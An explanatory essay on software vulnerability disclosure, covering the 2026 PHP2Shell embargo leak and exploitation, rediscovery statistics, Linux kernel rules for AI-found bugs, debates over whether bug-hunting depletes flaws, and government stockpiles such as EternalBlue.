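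Amazon runs a worldwide network of decoys. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's account of the first attempt to exploit the flaws, made on 17 October through a commercial service that hides users' addresses. Amazon thought the use of this service pointed to a real attacker but did not know how the person had learned of the flaws. Somebody might have leaked them, since several companies and distributors knew by then, or the attacker might have found them independently, as several honest teams had. A leak would suggest telling fewer people, while an independent discovery would mean that secrecy was already protecting users less than the developers believed.

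The PHP Foundation said that Calif "mistakenly published a video" of its exploit working, which people kept sharing after the firm deleted it. A forum user separately admitted to accidentally breaking the embargo, unaware of the restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The foundation brought its release forward by a day but had to finish packaging the patch before publishing it.

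PHP2Shell therefore only partly supports Madhavapeddy's argument. The rumours came before the rush of attempts, but people soon had much more information than small clues. The earliest known attempt also came two days before the rumours, so the rumours can't explain it.

The leak helped attackers. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reported that the first suspicious request reached its decoys about 16 hours before the patch. Amazon saw several more attempts in the early hours of 21 October, apparently by different people. The PHP Foundation had tracked the exploits circulating on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked.

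Defenders also learned from the leak. CrowdSec used it to write a filter that blocks suspicious requests, and had the filter running 3 hours and 47 minutes before the patch. By the time the CVE records appeared, the filter had blocked requests from 17 addresses. Other people shared temporary settings that might reduce the risk, though a PHP developer warned that only an upgrade would remove it.

Chainguard, which distributes ready-made software packages, had received the patch in advance so that its customers could update at the agreed time. It released packages containing the fix before that time, on 21 October. The PHP Foundation complained that any attacker could study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it.

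Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploitation justified the decision. Barnes (2026) disputed those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* and called the decision wrong. Amazon's data later confirmed that people had been trying to exploit the flaws, but not that they had succeeded. Even if Lorenc was right about the attacks, the decision protected his customers while increasing the risk to everyone else. If the packages had been ready, it would have been better to persuade the foundation to release the patch to all users a few hours early.

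*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that mass activity began shortly after the patches. Most of it was scanning, though some headlines described mass attacks. CrowdSec counted 1,187 addresses that sent PHP2Shell requests between 21 and 25 October. Half of them sent only one request, although the known techniques need several against the same server. On 22 October a single group of machines, most of which had previously attacked React2Shell, accounted for 405 new addresses in five hours.

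That day, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted millions of attempts. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had yet worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Some exploits worked on dedicated test machines but were much less reliable on servers busy with other people's requests.

Successful attacks followed within days. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity published evidence dated 24 October that an attacker had run code on one of his decoys. GreyNoise, another company that watches for attacks, counted more than 209,000 attempts by 28 October and confirmed two successes, both from the same address (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026).

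Attackers also obtained password data from a European government body, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). A suspected China-linked attacker combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to take full control of 25 servers, some of them in a network affiliated with the US government, as The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported.

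It is less clear whether attackers used AI than whether the finders did. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, distinguish between AI-assisted research, attempted attacks and confirmed break-ins, and argue that the evidence they reviewed was not enough to say that attackers had used AI. The reports on the government body and the 25 servers do describe signs of AI assistance, but they don't show that the attackers would have failed without it.

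The case also shows how much the choice of dates matters. The US agency added PHP2Shell to its catalogue on 26 October, five days after the CVE records, and that gap would make it an ordinary case in the series that Lbath and colleagues use. Mandiant might instead count from the patch to Amazon's first observed attempt, which gives −4 days because the attempt came before the patch.

By the end of October, website owners had largely averted a wave of mass hacks, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*. Companies and governments had taken hundreds of sites offline while they waited for the patch or installed it, and some Japanese banks had suspended online services. It is hard to tell how much these precautions helped, because the exploits were also less reliable than people had feared. In December, Irei (2026) still questioned in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether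 the industry had overreacted.

Some owners had no patch to install because PHP's developers fixed only version 8.2 and later. Of 5.1 million internet addresses counted as running PHP, at least 758,000 used versions that no longer receive updates. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a fix. Some software distributors adapt patches for older versions, but owners they don't reach must upgrade, block the attacks some other way or go offline. Attackers could use the patch for newer versions to learn about a flaw that would remain on these owners' servers.

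## How long a secret flaw stays secret

An embargo, like the one on PHP2Shell, protects users only from people who have not found the flaw for themselves. Waiting for the patch does users little harm if nobody else is going to find the flaw, but it leaves them exposed to any attackers who do find it.

In 2004 Eric Rescorla argued that an attacker would rarely find the same flaw as an honest researcher, because programs contained so many flaws and people came across them so randomly. If so, reporting flaws would mostly do harm, because the patches would alert attackers to flaws they would never have found otherwise. People who wanted disclosure deadlines assumed that attackers were likely to find the same flaws, and there was little evidence either way.

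### Counting second finders

Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), looked for evidence of rediscovery in Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit several people with reporting the same flaw. Those people may have worked together, so he checked the reports they had published and wrote to some of them. Of the 182 flaws that Microsoft credited to somebody between 2002 and 2004, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. Microsoft received three separate reports of one flaw between 6 May and 7 July 2004, and released a patch on 13 July. For another flaw, the second report came about fifteen months after the first report, and Microsoft still had no patch.

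Ozment's figure of 7.7% is enough to show that rediscovery happens fairly often, but it is probably too low. He could count a second report only if it arrived before the patch, which usually took less than three months, and only if Microsoft credited it. He also couldn't count rediscoveries by attackers, who had no reason to tell Microsoft.

Ablon's 2017 talk *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, about her work with Andy Bogart at RAND, drew on a much rarer source. A private group that finds flaws and writes exploits for them had shared information about 207 of its exploits from 2002 to 2016. The researchers treated the group as a stand-in for a government agency. They divided the period into intervals and, at the end of each, calculated the share of the group's secret flaws that other people had found and made public. They removed those flaws and added the group's new ones before the next count.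 The median share was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the whole period, 40% of the flaws became public.

Another of Ablon's results suggests that 5.7% a year is too low. A quarter of the flaws had become public within about a year and a half, whereas a steady 5.7% a year would have exposed only about 8%. The difference may arise partly because 5.7% is a median, which gives little weight to years in which many flaws became public. The group also revealed some flaws itself, which may have shortened the average life without anyone rediscovering them.

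Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used a larger sample of 2,679 flaws, nearly all rated high or critical, from the records of four open-source projects. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure is the least reliable because it comes from two rediscoveries among 57 flaws. The project's records credit only one finder for Heartbleed, although two teams found it within days of each other.

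The abstract of the first version, reproduced in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), had put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20% a year. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, explained that many of the apparent Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system, and others from the same person reporting a flaw twice. The researchers then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand. They still counted a flaw if both Google's system and an outsider had found it, which is reasonable because attackers can run similar tools.

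| | Microsoft bulletins | RAND's private collection | Open-source bug records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 182, from 2002 to 2004 | 207, from 2002 to 2016 | 2,679, from 2009 to 2017 |
| What counts as rediscovery | A second independent report to Microsoft | Somebody outside the group makes the flaw public | A report from a second party |
| Period | Until the patch | One year | Mostly until the patch |
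| Result | 7.7% | 5.7% | 12.7% |

### Private collections and public records

The RAND figure of 5.7% measures how often one group's secret flaws became public. If a criminal or a foreign spy agency found the same flaw and kept quiet, the researchers had no way of knowing. The true rate at which others find such flaws is therefore probably higher. Ablon says it would be better to compare several private collections.

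Public bug records are biased the other way, toward flaws that are easy to find. The rewards vendors pay for reports also attract many people to the same few programs. A group that wants its exploits to keep working has good reason to prefer flaws that others will miss. About 60% of the flaws RAND studied were in closed-source programs, while all of those in the 2017 bug records were in open-source ones.

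Herr and colleagues list errors that can raise or lower the count of rediscoveries. Some people inflate it by reporting a flaw under several names to collect extra rewards. Vendors lower it because they often don't record a second report of a flaw that their own staff have already found. Rediscovery also varies with severity. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told them that second finders had reported 16.9% of its most severe flaws but 28.1% of those in the next category.

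The public records are the better guide for a researcher waiting for Google to fix Chrome, while RAND's figure is more relevant to an agency that wants to keep an exploit for years. Neither measures how often attackers find a flaw that someone has already reported in good faith, which matters most for an embargo.

### From a yearly rate to an embargo

If the chance that somebody else finds a flaw within a year is *r*, and the rate stays constant, then the chance that somebody finds it within *t* days is

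*P* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*t*/365).

Here 1 − *r* is the chance that the flaw stays undiscovered for a year, and (1 − *r*) raised to the power *t*/365 is the chance that it stays undiscovered for *t* days. RAND's rate of 5.7% a year therefore gives about a 1.4% chance of discovery during a 90-day embargo. Even a rate of 20% a year gives only about 5.4%, so a finder can usually wait for the vendor with little risk that someone else will discover the flaw.

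Now suppose that a new finder arrives every 30 days on average. The yearly chance is then almost 100%, and the formula is easier to write as *P* = 1 − *e*^(−*t*/30), where *t* is in days. Over 90 days this gives about 95%.

| Length of embargo | 5.7% a year | 20% a year | A new finder every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 0.4% | 21% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 1.8% | 63% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 5.4% | 95% |

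The last column includes honest finders, who do no harm by rediscovering the flaw. If one finder in ten is an attacker, an attacker finds the flaw every 300 days on average. The chance of this happening during a 90-day embargo is about 26%, which is still a large risk but much smaller than 95%.

The Android records don't fit a constant rate. At a constant 21.9% a year, other people would have reported about 6% of the flaws within three months, but the actual figure was 20.2%. Chrome's rediscoveries also came early. Other people had reported 9.5% of its flaws within three months, and hardly any more by the end of the year.

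The reports may have stopped because people find the easy flaws quickly and leave the hard ones. In that case, a flaw that survives the first few months is fairly likely to stay secret. But the reports may also have stopped because the patches came out, since few people report a flaw that everyone already knows about. If so, the yearly figure greatly understates the chance that someone else would find a flaw kept secret for a year. Had reports of the Android flaws continued at the pace of the first three months, second finders would have reported about 60% of them within a year. The records can't show how much each explanation contributes.

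### More finders with the same tools

These estimates were all made before AI systems began finding flaws in real software. Since then, the number of people who find flaws has grown quickly. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 distinct finders credited in CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 3,987 in the same months of 2025. Only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, so the real number of finders is probably higher. First-time finders received 70% of the credits in 2026. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%.

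More finders should mean more rediscovery, but their number alone doesn't raise the rate much. If 2.6 times as many people search just as hard as before, a 5.7% yearly chance of rediscovery becomes about 14%, and the chance during a 90-day embargo rises from 1.4% to 3.7%. If the yearly chance starts at 20%, the 90-day chance rises from 5.4% to 13%. The number of records that name a finder also doubled, so many of the new finders were evidently finding different flaws. For rediscovery to get near 95%, finders would have to search much faster or look in the same places.

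People who use the same tool often look in the same places. Ozment gave this as one reason for rediscovery, along with fashions in research. When somebody describes a new kind of flaw, others search popular programs for examples of it. Researchers can also turn to a new kind of target, as they did between August and October 2004, when they published 22 flaws in image-processing libraries.

When a new AI model comes out, many people can start using it to look for flaws at once. Suppose 100 people run the model on the same program that day, and each has a 3% chance of finding a particular flaw. If one of them finds it, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the other 99 does too. If none of them finds it, the flaw may stay secret until a better model appears. Most of the risk that someone else finds the flaw comes on the first day, so cutting the embargo from 90 days to seven would hardly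 reduce it.

How long a flaw has stayed secret also becomes a poor guide to how much longer it will. The OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found had gone unnoticed for 27 years, but anyone with a similar model might have found it the same week. Heartbleed shows that discoveries could cluster even before AI. It went unnoticed for two years, then was found twice within a week. If discoveries came at a constant rate, the chance of a second one so soon would be perhaps 1%. However, people remember Heartbleed partly because it was so unusual.

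### The Linux kernel's rules

The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have decided that embargoes don't make sense for bugs found with AI. An older version of the kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page asked people to report security bugs privately unless they were trivial to discover, for example with a widely available scanner. Once a fix was ready, the kernel team could delay publishing it for up to seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases.

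In May 2026 the Linux kernel maintainers added a rule that finders should treat AI-assisted discoveries as public, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. They expanded the rule in November, writing that such bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day" and that keeping one private "would protect nobody" (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*).

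Under the November rules, a finder publicly posts the fix and a description of the bug, but leaves out how to exploit it. The finder sends the *reproducer*, the code or steps that trigger the bug, privately to the maintainers with a reference to the public patch. Urgent bugs that are easy to exploit and threaten many users still go to the kernel's private security list.

Public fixes also get more scrutiny before they go into the kernel. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, notes that many go through automated tests and an automated reviewer. A private fix misses these checks, and the maintainers have to post it publicly eventually anyway.

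Attackers can study the published fix, a weakness the policy shares with Culp's proposal. This may matter more for the kernel because many people get it from a distribution such as Ubuntu, whose staff need time to test and send out a fix. An earlier version of the Linux kernel documentation gave this as a reason to coordinate with distributions before publishing.

Suppose a distribution needs five days to do this work. With a seven-day embargo, it can work in secret and release the fix on day seven, when attackers first see it. Without an embargo, users get the fix on day five, but attackers have had those five days to study it. The embargo therefore adds two days of exposure to attackers who had found the bug themselves and removes five days of exposure to those who learn of it from the fix. With these invented numbers, fixing the bug in public is better only if the first group would do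 more than two and a half times as much harm per day as the second.

So an embargo can help even when rediscovery is certain. The maintainers' claim that it "would protect nobody" is too strong, because it is true only if everyone who could attack already knows about the bug. Same-day reports from several researchers are a good reason to suspect that attackers have found the bug too, but they don't prove it. The maintainers are well placed to count duplicate reports, and publishing the count would make their case much easier to judge.

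The risk of attacks based on the fix may also be smaller than it seems, since the US agency's catalogue had not shown attacks speeding up by mid-July 2026. The kernel's embargoes were already short, so ending them gives up days of secrecy, while a vendor with a 90-day deadline would give up months.

A harder problem is that the rule depends on whether AI helped find the bug. The older exception for scanners depended on whether anyone could repeat the discovery, which is a better test. A short embargo could still make sense if an expert spent weeks finding a bug with a model that few others can use. Keeping a bug private would achieve little if a free model would find it in minutes, even if the person who reported it found it by hand. The maintainers also have to rely on finders to say whether they used AI, and a finder who wants an embargo has a reason not to mention it.

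## Does finding flaws use them up?

Full disclosure, deadlines and the Linux kernel's rules all assume that people should look for flaws and fix them, but some people in the field doubted this. *When to Shed Light* (Fisher, 2003) reported an argument that programs contain practically unlimited flaws, so fixing a handful each year changes nothing, while publishing them helps attackers. Pete Lindstrom, an industry analyst, thought that the people who spent all day looking for flaws would do more good designing defences. David Litchfield, who found flaws for a living, replied that new ones had become considerably harder to find within a year because the easy ones had gone, but neither man gave any figures.

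### The case against looking

Rescorla turned this doubt into a calculation in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, presented at a workshop in 2004 and published in a journal in 2005. If a program contains so many flaws that attackers rarely find the same one as a researcher, then fixing one barely lowers the attackers' chance of finding another. In that case, a researcher who reports a flaw, even with a patch, certainly harms people who have not installed the patch, to prevent harm that was unlikely.

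Suppose that attackers do damage *D* after a flaw becomes public, and that if they find it first, they do extra damage *E* while it is still secret. If the researcher reports the flaw, users lose *D*. If she keeps quiet, they lose nothing unless attackers find it. In that case they lose *D* + *E*, because somebody eventually notices the attacks and the flaw becomes public anyway. If *r* is the chance that attackers find it, reporting reduces the damage only if

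*r* × (*D* + *E*) > *D*.

The secret attacks would have to do more than nine times as much damage as the public ones when *r* is 10%, but only about 5% as much when *r* is 95%.

Rescorla deliberately biased his analysis in favour of disclosure by assuming that only attackers rediscover flaws. He also considered the case where they eventually find every flaw. Silence would then only postpone the damage, but he gave later damage less weight, as economists do with future money. At a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting would be worthwhile only if the secret attacks added at least 12% to the damage. At a discount rate of 12%, they would have to add about half.

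He thought even 10% was unlikely, because victims notice attacks and attackers leak secrets, and he cited a claim that this takes about a month. Bilge and Dumitraş later found an average of 312 days, which suggests that he underestimated *E*, although most of the attacks they studied reached few computers.

### Looking for a decline

Researchers can't count undiscovered flaws, so Rescorla looked for depletion indirectly. If a version of a program has a limited number of flaws and people keep removing them, reports of new flaws should become rarer as that version ages.

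He took the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, and selected 1,678 flaws in the programs with the most entries. For 1,391 of them, he could estimate when the flaw had entered the code from the release date of the earliest affected version. He then examined Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 separately, and found no reliable decline in the rate of discovery for any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

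Pooling all the flaws did show a decline in the rate of discovery, with half of them found in about two and a half years. Rescorla knew that this figure exaggerated depletion, because recent programs were too new to contain old flaws. He concluded only that the true rate might be constant.

Failing to detect a decline is weak evidence that there is none, especially in samples as small as 39 flaws for FreeBSD and 51 for Red Hat. The trend lines sloped downwards for three of the four programs and all four yearly groups, though mostly by amounts that chance could explain.

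Rescorla admitted that ICAT's version numbers were often wrong or missing and that he could not measure how hard people were searching for flaws. He also accepted that research into new types of flaw or automatic ways of finding flaws might well be worthwhile.

Friedrichs, a manager at the security company Symantec, objected that programs do improve if people examine them enough, and that Rescorla's data did not measure how much scrutiny each program had received. This gap is serious because if twice as many people search a program and the number of reports stays the same, its flaws have become harder to find.

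Cramer (2004) pointed out that some types of flaw turn up in clusters, whereas Rescorla's model assumed that every remaining flaw was equally likely to be found next. Without that assumption, rediscovery could be common even if there are many flaws.

### OpenBSD from 1998 to 2005

In 2006 Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data in *Milk or Wine*. OpenBSD's developers keep a public record of every change, so Ozment and Schechter could read the old source code to find when each flaw was introduced. They followed the system through fifteen versions, from the May 1998 release until November 2005.

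Of the 140 flaws reported in that time, 87 were already in the first version. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. In the best-fitting statistical model, the rate fell from about one every 20 days to one every 42. The decline was slow, since people took at least 2.6 years to find half the flaws. It also started later than Ozment had estimated from a smaller sample the year before.

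This is good evidence that depletion can happen, but OpenBSD is an unusual system. Ozment and Schechter chose it because its developers cared a lot about security. If even OpenBSD had shown no decline, other systems presumably wouldn't either, but a decline in OpenBSD is weak evidence about less careful projects. Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure effort either, so people may have lost interest in the old code. Better dates may not explain why they disagreed with Rescorla, since he believed that the errors in his dates made depletion look faster than it was.

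Their model implied that the first version had contained about 129 flaws in 10.1 million lines of code, and that people had found two-thirds of them. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) gave a rule of thumb of one serious flaw per 3,000 lines of typical commercial code. At that rate, the first version would have contained about 3,400. OpenBSD's developers had audited their code, so it should have had fewer. But the model could only extrapolate from the kinds of flaw that people at the time knew how to find.

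Such a model can miss flaws like the 27-year-old one that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) recalls adding the faulty networking code in November 1998, six months after the study's starting point. Nobody reported the flaw during the study's remaining seven years.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that OpenBSD and Firefox both became less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. XRDS's *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* compared many projects and found no general rise or fall in security bugs, though some projects had strong trends up or down. Whether searching depletes flaws may therefore depend on the program.

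### Sparse or plentiful

Schneier (2014) asked in *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* whether software flaws are sparse or plentiful. If they are sparse, every fix improves security, because people can find and fix most of them. If they are plentiful, as he thought they seemed to be, two countries' hackers will mostly find different flaws, so one country's fixes will rarely remove flaws the other has found. In a keynote at Black Hat that August, security researcher Dan Geer said that if flaws are plentiful, fixing one more is essentially irrelevant to security and wastes the effort spent finding it.

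Suppose people remove 100 flaws from each of two programs, leaving 200 in one and 100,000 in the other. All the flaws are equally easy to find, and an attacker already knows ten in each program.

| | 200 flaws remain | 100,000 flaws remain |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws before the fixes | 300 | 100,100 |
| Fall in the rate at which the attacker finds new flaws | 33% | 0.1% |
| How many of the attacker's ten flaws the fixes remove, on average | 3.3 | 0.01 |

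The fixes remove a third of the flaws the attacker knows about in the first program and almost none in the second. But publishing the fixes could cause as many attacks on unpatched users of the second program as on those of the first.

The total number of flaws matters less than the number that attackers can find. Most of the 100,000 flaws might be so obscure that nobody will ever find them. In Anderson's model, a program never runs out of flaws, but it does run out of easy ones, as Litchfield said. A better tool makes more flaws easy to find, so an AI system can find many flaws in a program where human searchers had started to find few.

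### The surge of 2026

The records for 2026 fit this explanation. Lbath and colleagues found that the monthly number of CVE records nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The total for those ten months was 89,749, up from 39,638 in 2025.

The new flaws were also more serious. The share rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. It rose even when Lbath and colleagues compared only records from the same issuers, or only flaws of the same types. Among flaws in code they could date, severe ones at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025.

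People have been finding more flaws, including more old ones, so there is no sign yet that flaws are running out. The evidence on age is limited, though, because the age of the code is known for most Linux kernel records but for only 2 to 3% of the others. Most of the increase in old flaws also came from the general rise in records, and old flaws' share of the dated records rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points.

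The surge can't show whether the flaws will run out, because a small supply and a huge one can look alike while people search harder every month. Suppose one group of programs contains 10,000 flaws and another contains a million. People find and fix 1,000 in each group in the first month, then double their search effort every month.

| Month | Flaws found if there were 10,000 | Flaws found if there were 1,000,000 |
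|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 1,998 |
| 3 | 2,880 | 3,988 |
| 4 | 3,456 | 7,944 |
| 5 | 864, and none remain | 15,761 |

Discoveries surged in both groups for four months. Somebody who knew that effort was doubling could have seen the difference between the groups early, because discoveries in the smaller group grew more slowly than effort. Nobody has such a measure of effort for real software, a gap Friedrichs noticed in 2004. Reporting flaws also depletes them only if somebody fixes them, and most flaws reported in bulk remain unfixed.

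The year did provide evidence against another part of Rescorla's argument. Willy Tarreau, a Linux kernel developer quoted in Willison (2026), said that different people now report the same kernel bug "on a daily basis", which had never happened before. Rescorla expected finders to overlap rarely if flaws were plentiful. Flaws now seem plentiful, but finders with similar tools overlap anyway. If attackers use those tools too, *r* is higher, and reporting a flaw can be worthwhile even when it doesn't visibly reduce the total number of flaws. Keeping a flaw secret also achieves less when an honest finder is likely to report it soon.

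### After the old code

Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI systems have searched all the existing code. Tarreau suspected people were reporting kernel bugs faster than programmers were writing them, and hoped they were "purging a long backlog" (quoted in rgmoore, 2026, *Significant raise of reports*).

Stenberg (2026), in *Approaching zero bugs?*, is less sure. He leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and points out that fixes and new features both introduce bugs, and that future tools will find bugs today's tools miss. He proposed checking how long newly reported flaws have been in the code, because once tools can find nearly every flaw, only recent ones should remain.

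In April 2026 the average age of curl's flaws had not started to fall. The average changes slowly because Stenberg included every flaw ever reported in curl. A thorough search of old code should also raise the average before lowering it. That October, a single release was due to fix 22 flaws, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

Both forecasts could be right. Suppose that developers add 50 flaws to a program each month and that finders remove 5% of all its flaws each month. The total settles at 1,000, where finders remove 50 a month. If a better tool lets them remove 10%, they remove 100 in the first month, but the monthly number falls back towards 50 as the total shrinks towards 500. The surge ends, but the program still has about 500 flaws, and another improvement in tools would start another surge. If AI helped the developers write twice as much code of the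 same quality, the total would climb back to 1,000.

Lasting progress therefore also depends on how many flaws developers add. In OpenBSD, code from the two versions after May 1998 had about two and a half to four times as many reported flaws per line as the original code. Some of the new code provided security features, which probably attracted extra attention. rgmoore wants AI systems to check code as strictly before it is added to the kernel as they do afterwards.

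Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* for eliminating whole types of flaw instead of fixing them one at a time. Gaynor once helped a team whose program built every database query unsafely. They moved all the queries to one safe function and banned any other method. In a week or two, this removed thousands of flaws and stopped developers from adding more.

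There is evidence that this can work on a large scale. Lbath and colleagues cite figures from Google, which has been writing new Android code in languages that prevent common mistakes in handling memory. Such mistakes fell from 76% of the Android platform's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. Linux maintainers have also removed flaws by deleting code. TechSpot (2026) reported that they had dropped old drivers and an entire subsystem, which together contained dozens of known flaws.

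Rescorla objected mainly to the routine publication of more flaws of familiar types. Even if fixing one such flaw achieves little, finding it can show developers which unsafe method to ban.

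## Stockpiles of undisclosed flaws: governments and AI developers

Finding flaws helps users only if somebody fixes them, and some finders don't want a fix or can't get one. A *stockpile* is a collection of vulnerabilities known to its holder but not to the public. Spy agencies build stockpiles so they can break into other people's computers. Vendors, regulators and AI developers can also build one up by accident, when reports arrive faster than anyone can deal with them.

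A stockpile endangers users because somebody may steal it, other people may find the same flaws, and the holder may benefit from leaving users unprotected. Unlike rediscovery, theft exposes the whole collection at once. Suppose an agency holds 100 flaws. If attackers have a 5% chance of finding each one in a given year, they will find about five a year, at different times, and vendors can respond to them one by one. If there is instead a 5% chance each year that somebody steals the collection, the yearly average is still five, but attackers get nothing in nineteen years out of twenty and all 100 flaws in the other, along with any exploits the agency has written.

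### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" are the different agencies' interests in the decision. The government set up the process in 2010, revived it in 2014 and published its rules in a charter in November 2017.

Under the charter, an agency that obtains a new flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five more business days to claim an interest. If their specialists can't agree, the Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if necessary. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security as well as Defense and the CIA. An agency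 that loses the vote can appeal to the White House. If the board decides to disclose a flaw, it aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. Each year it reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret.

The board weighs four kinds of interest:

- defence, including how many people use the product, how likely adversaries are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch;
- the flaw's value for spying, policing and military operations;
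- the government's relations with technology companies;
- its relations with other countries.

Agreements with suppliers can keep a flaw out of the review process. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead attacker's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details.

The public learns very little about the results. Agencies must give Congress a yearly count of the flaws they disclose. The first published count, for fiscal year 2023, was 39, including ten flaws that had entered the process in earlier years. The number of flaws the government keeps is secret, but Jason Healey, a researcher who studied the question in 2016, estimated it was in the dozens.

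### EternalBlue

The best-documented failure of a government stockpile is EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| By about 2012 | The NSA is using EternalBlue |
| August 2016 | A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers starts publishing stolen NSA tools |
| Early 2017 | The NSA tells Microsoft about the flaw |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch |
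| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry worm uses it to spread around the world |
| 27 June 2017 | NotPetya, a more destructive worm, uses it too |

The *Washington Post* reported that month that the NSA had used the exploit for more than five years, and that officials had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep. WannaCry, which the US and British governments blamed on North Korea, encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded a ransom. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

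The NSA's defenders can point out that it warned Microsoft, and that the patch came out 59 days before WannaCry. They can also argue that an earlier warning might only have brought the damage sooner. Microsoft patched a similar Windows flaw in October 2008, and within weeks somebody released Conficker, a worm that exploited it and infected millions of machines.

But the dates also suggest that the stolen exploit helped the attackers. For a month they had only the patch to study, and no worm appeared. WannaCry appeared four weeks after they got a working exploit. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, attackers would have had to write their own exploit, and by 2017 most owners would have updated or replaced their computers. Users would probably have been safer, but nobody outside the government can say what intelligence the NSA would have lost.

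Nobody is known to have found the EternalBlue flaw independently in those years. At RAND's rate of rediscovery, there was about a 25% chance that someone would within five years. Using an exploit can also reveal it to others. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that a group linked to China had started using versions of related NSA tools in March 2016, before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec suspected that the group had reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack.

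It isn't public whether the equities process ever considered EternalBlue, and the charter came out six months after WannaCry. Even under the charter, the board decides about one flaw at a time, so each decision to keep one secret may look reasonable while the whole collection becomes increasingly valuable to steal.

### A process built for dozens of flaws

Michael Daniel, the Obama administration's cybersecurity coordinator, ran the process for deciding which flaws the government keeps for its own attacks. In *After the Flood* (2026), he and Healey argued that this process must change because of the number of flaws AI is about to uncover. They recalled that the NSA itself had wanted to tell vendors about some flaws because they were so dangerous, so the process did not begin as a restraint imposed on unwilling hackers.

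The volume alone would be a problem. A board that meets monthly and discloses 39 flaws a year can discuss each of them, but AI developers already find far more. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company's models had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities in six months and that its staff had reviewed about 6,000. An agency that confirmed flaws as fast as Anthropic's staff reviewed them would send the board about 1,000 a month.

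AI also changes the value of a secret flaw. In *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, Ofonagoro (2026) described how faster discovery could leave governments with fewer usable exploits, since others would find and report the flaws behind them. That favours disclosure, because an agency gives up less by reporting a flaw that would soon become useless. An agency with a good model can also easily replace a flaw it discloses. But that ease could lead it to hoard, because an agency that wants constant access to a target will keep several spares if each flaw might last only a few months.

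The case for changing the process therefore doesn't settle whether the new process should favor disclosure or secrecy. A board that can't examine every flaw needs a default. Disclosing flaws unless an agency argues against it would have very different effects from keeping them secret unless somebody objects.

### Compulsory reporting in China and Europe

The American process covers flaws that the government already knows about. China and the European Union instead require vendors to tell the authorities about flaws in their products.

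| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Government agencies | Vendors | Vendors |
| Which flaws | New ones that agencies obtain | Any flaw in the vendor's product | Those that attackers are already using |
| How soon | No fixed time | Two days | A warning in 24 hours and details in 72 |
| To whom | The equities secretariat | The industry ministry | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
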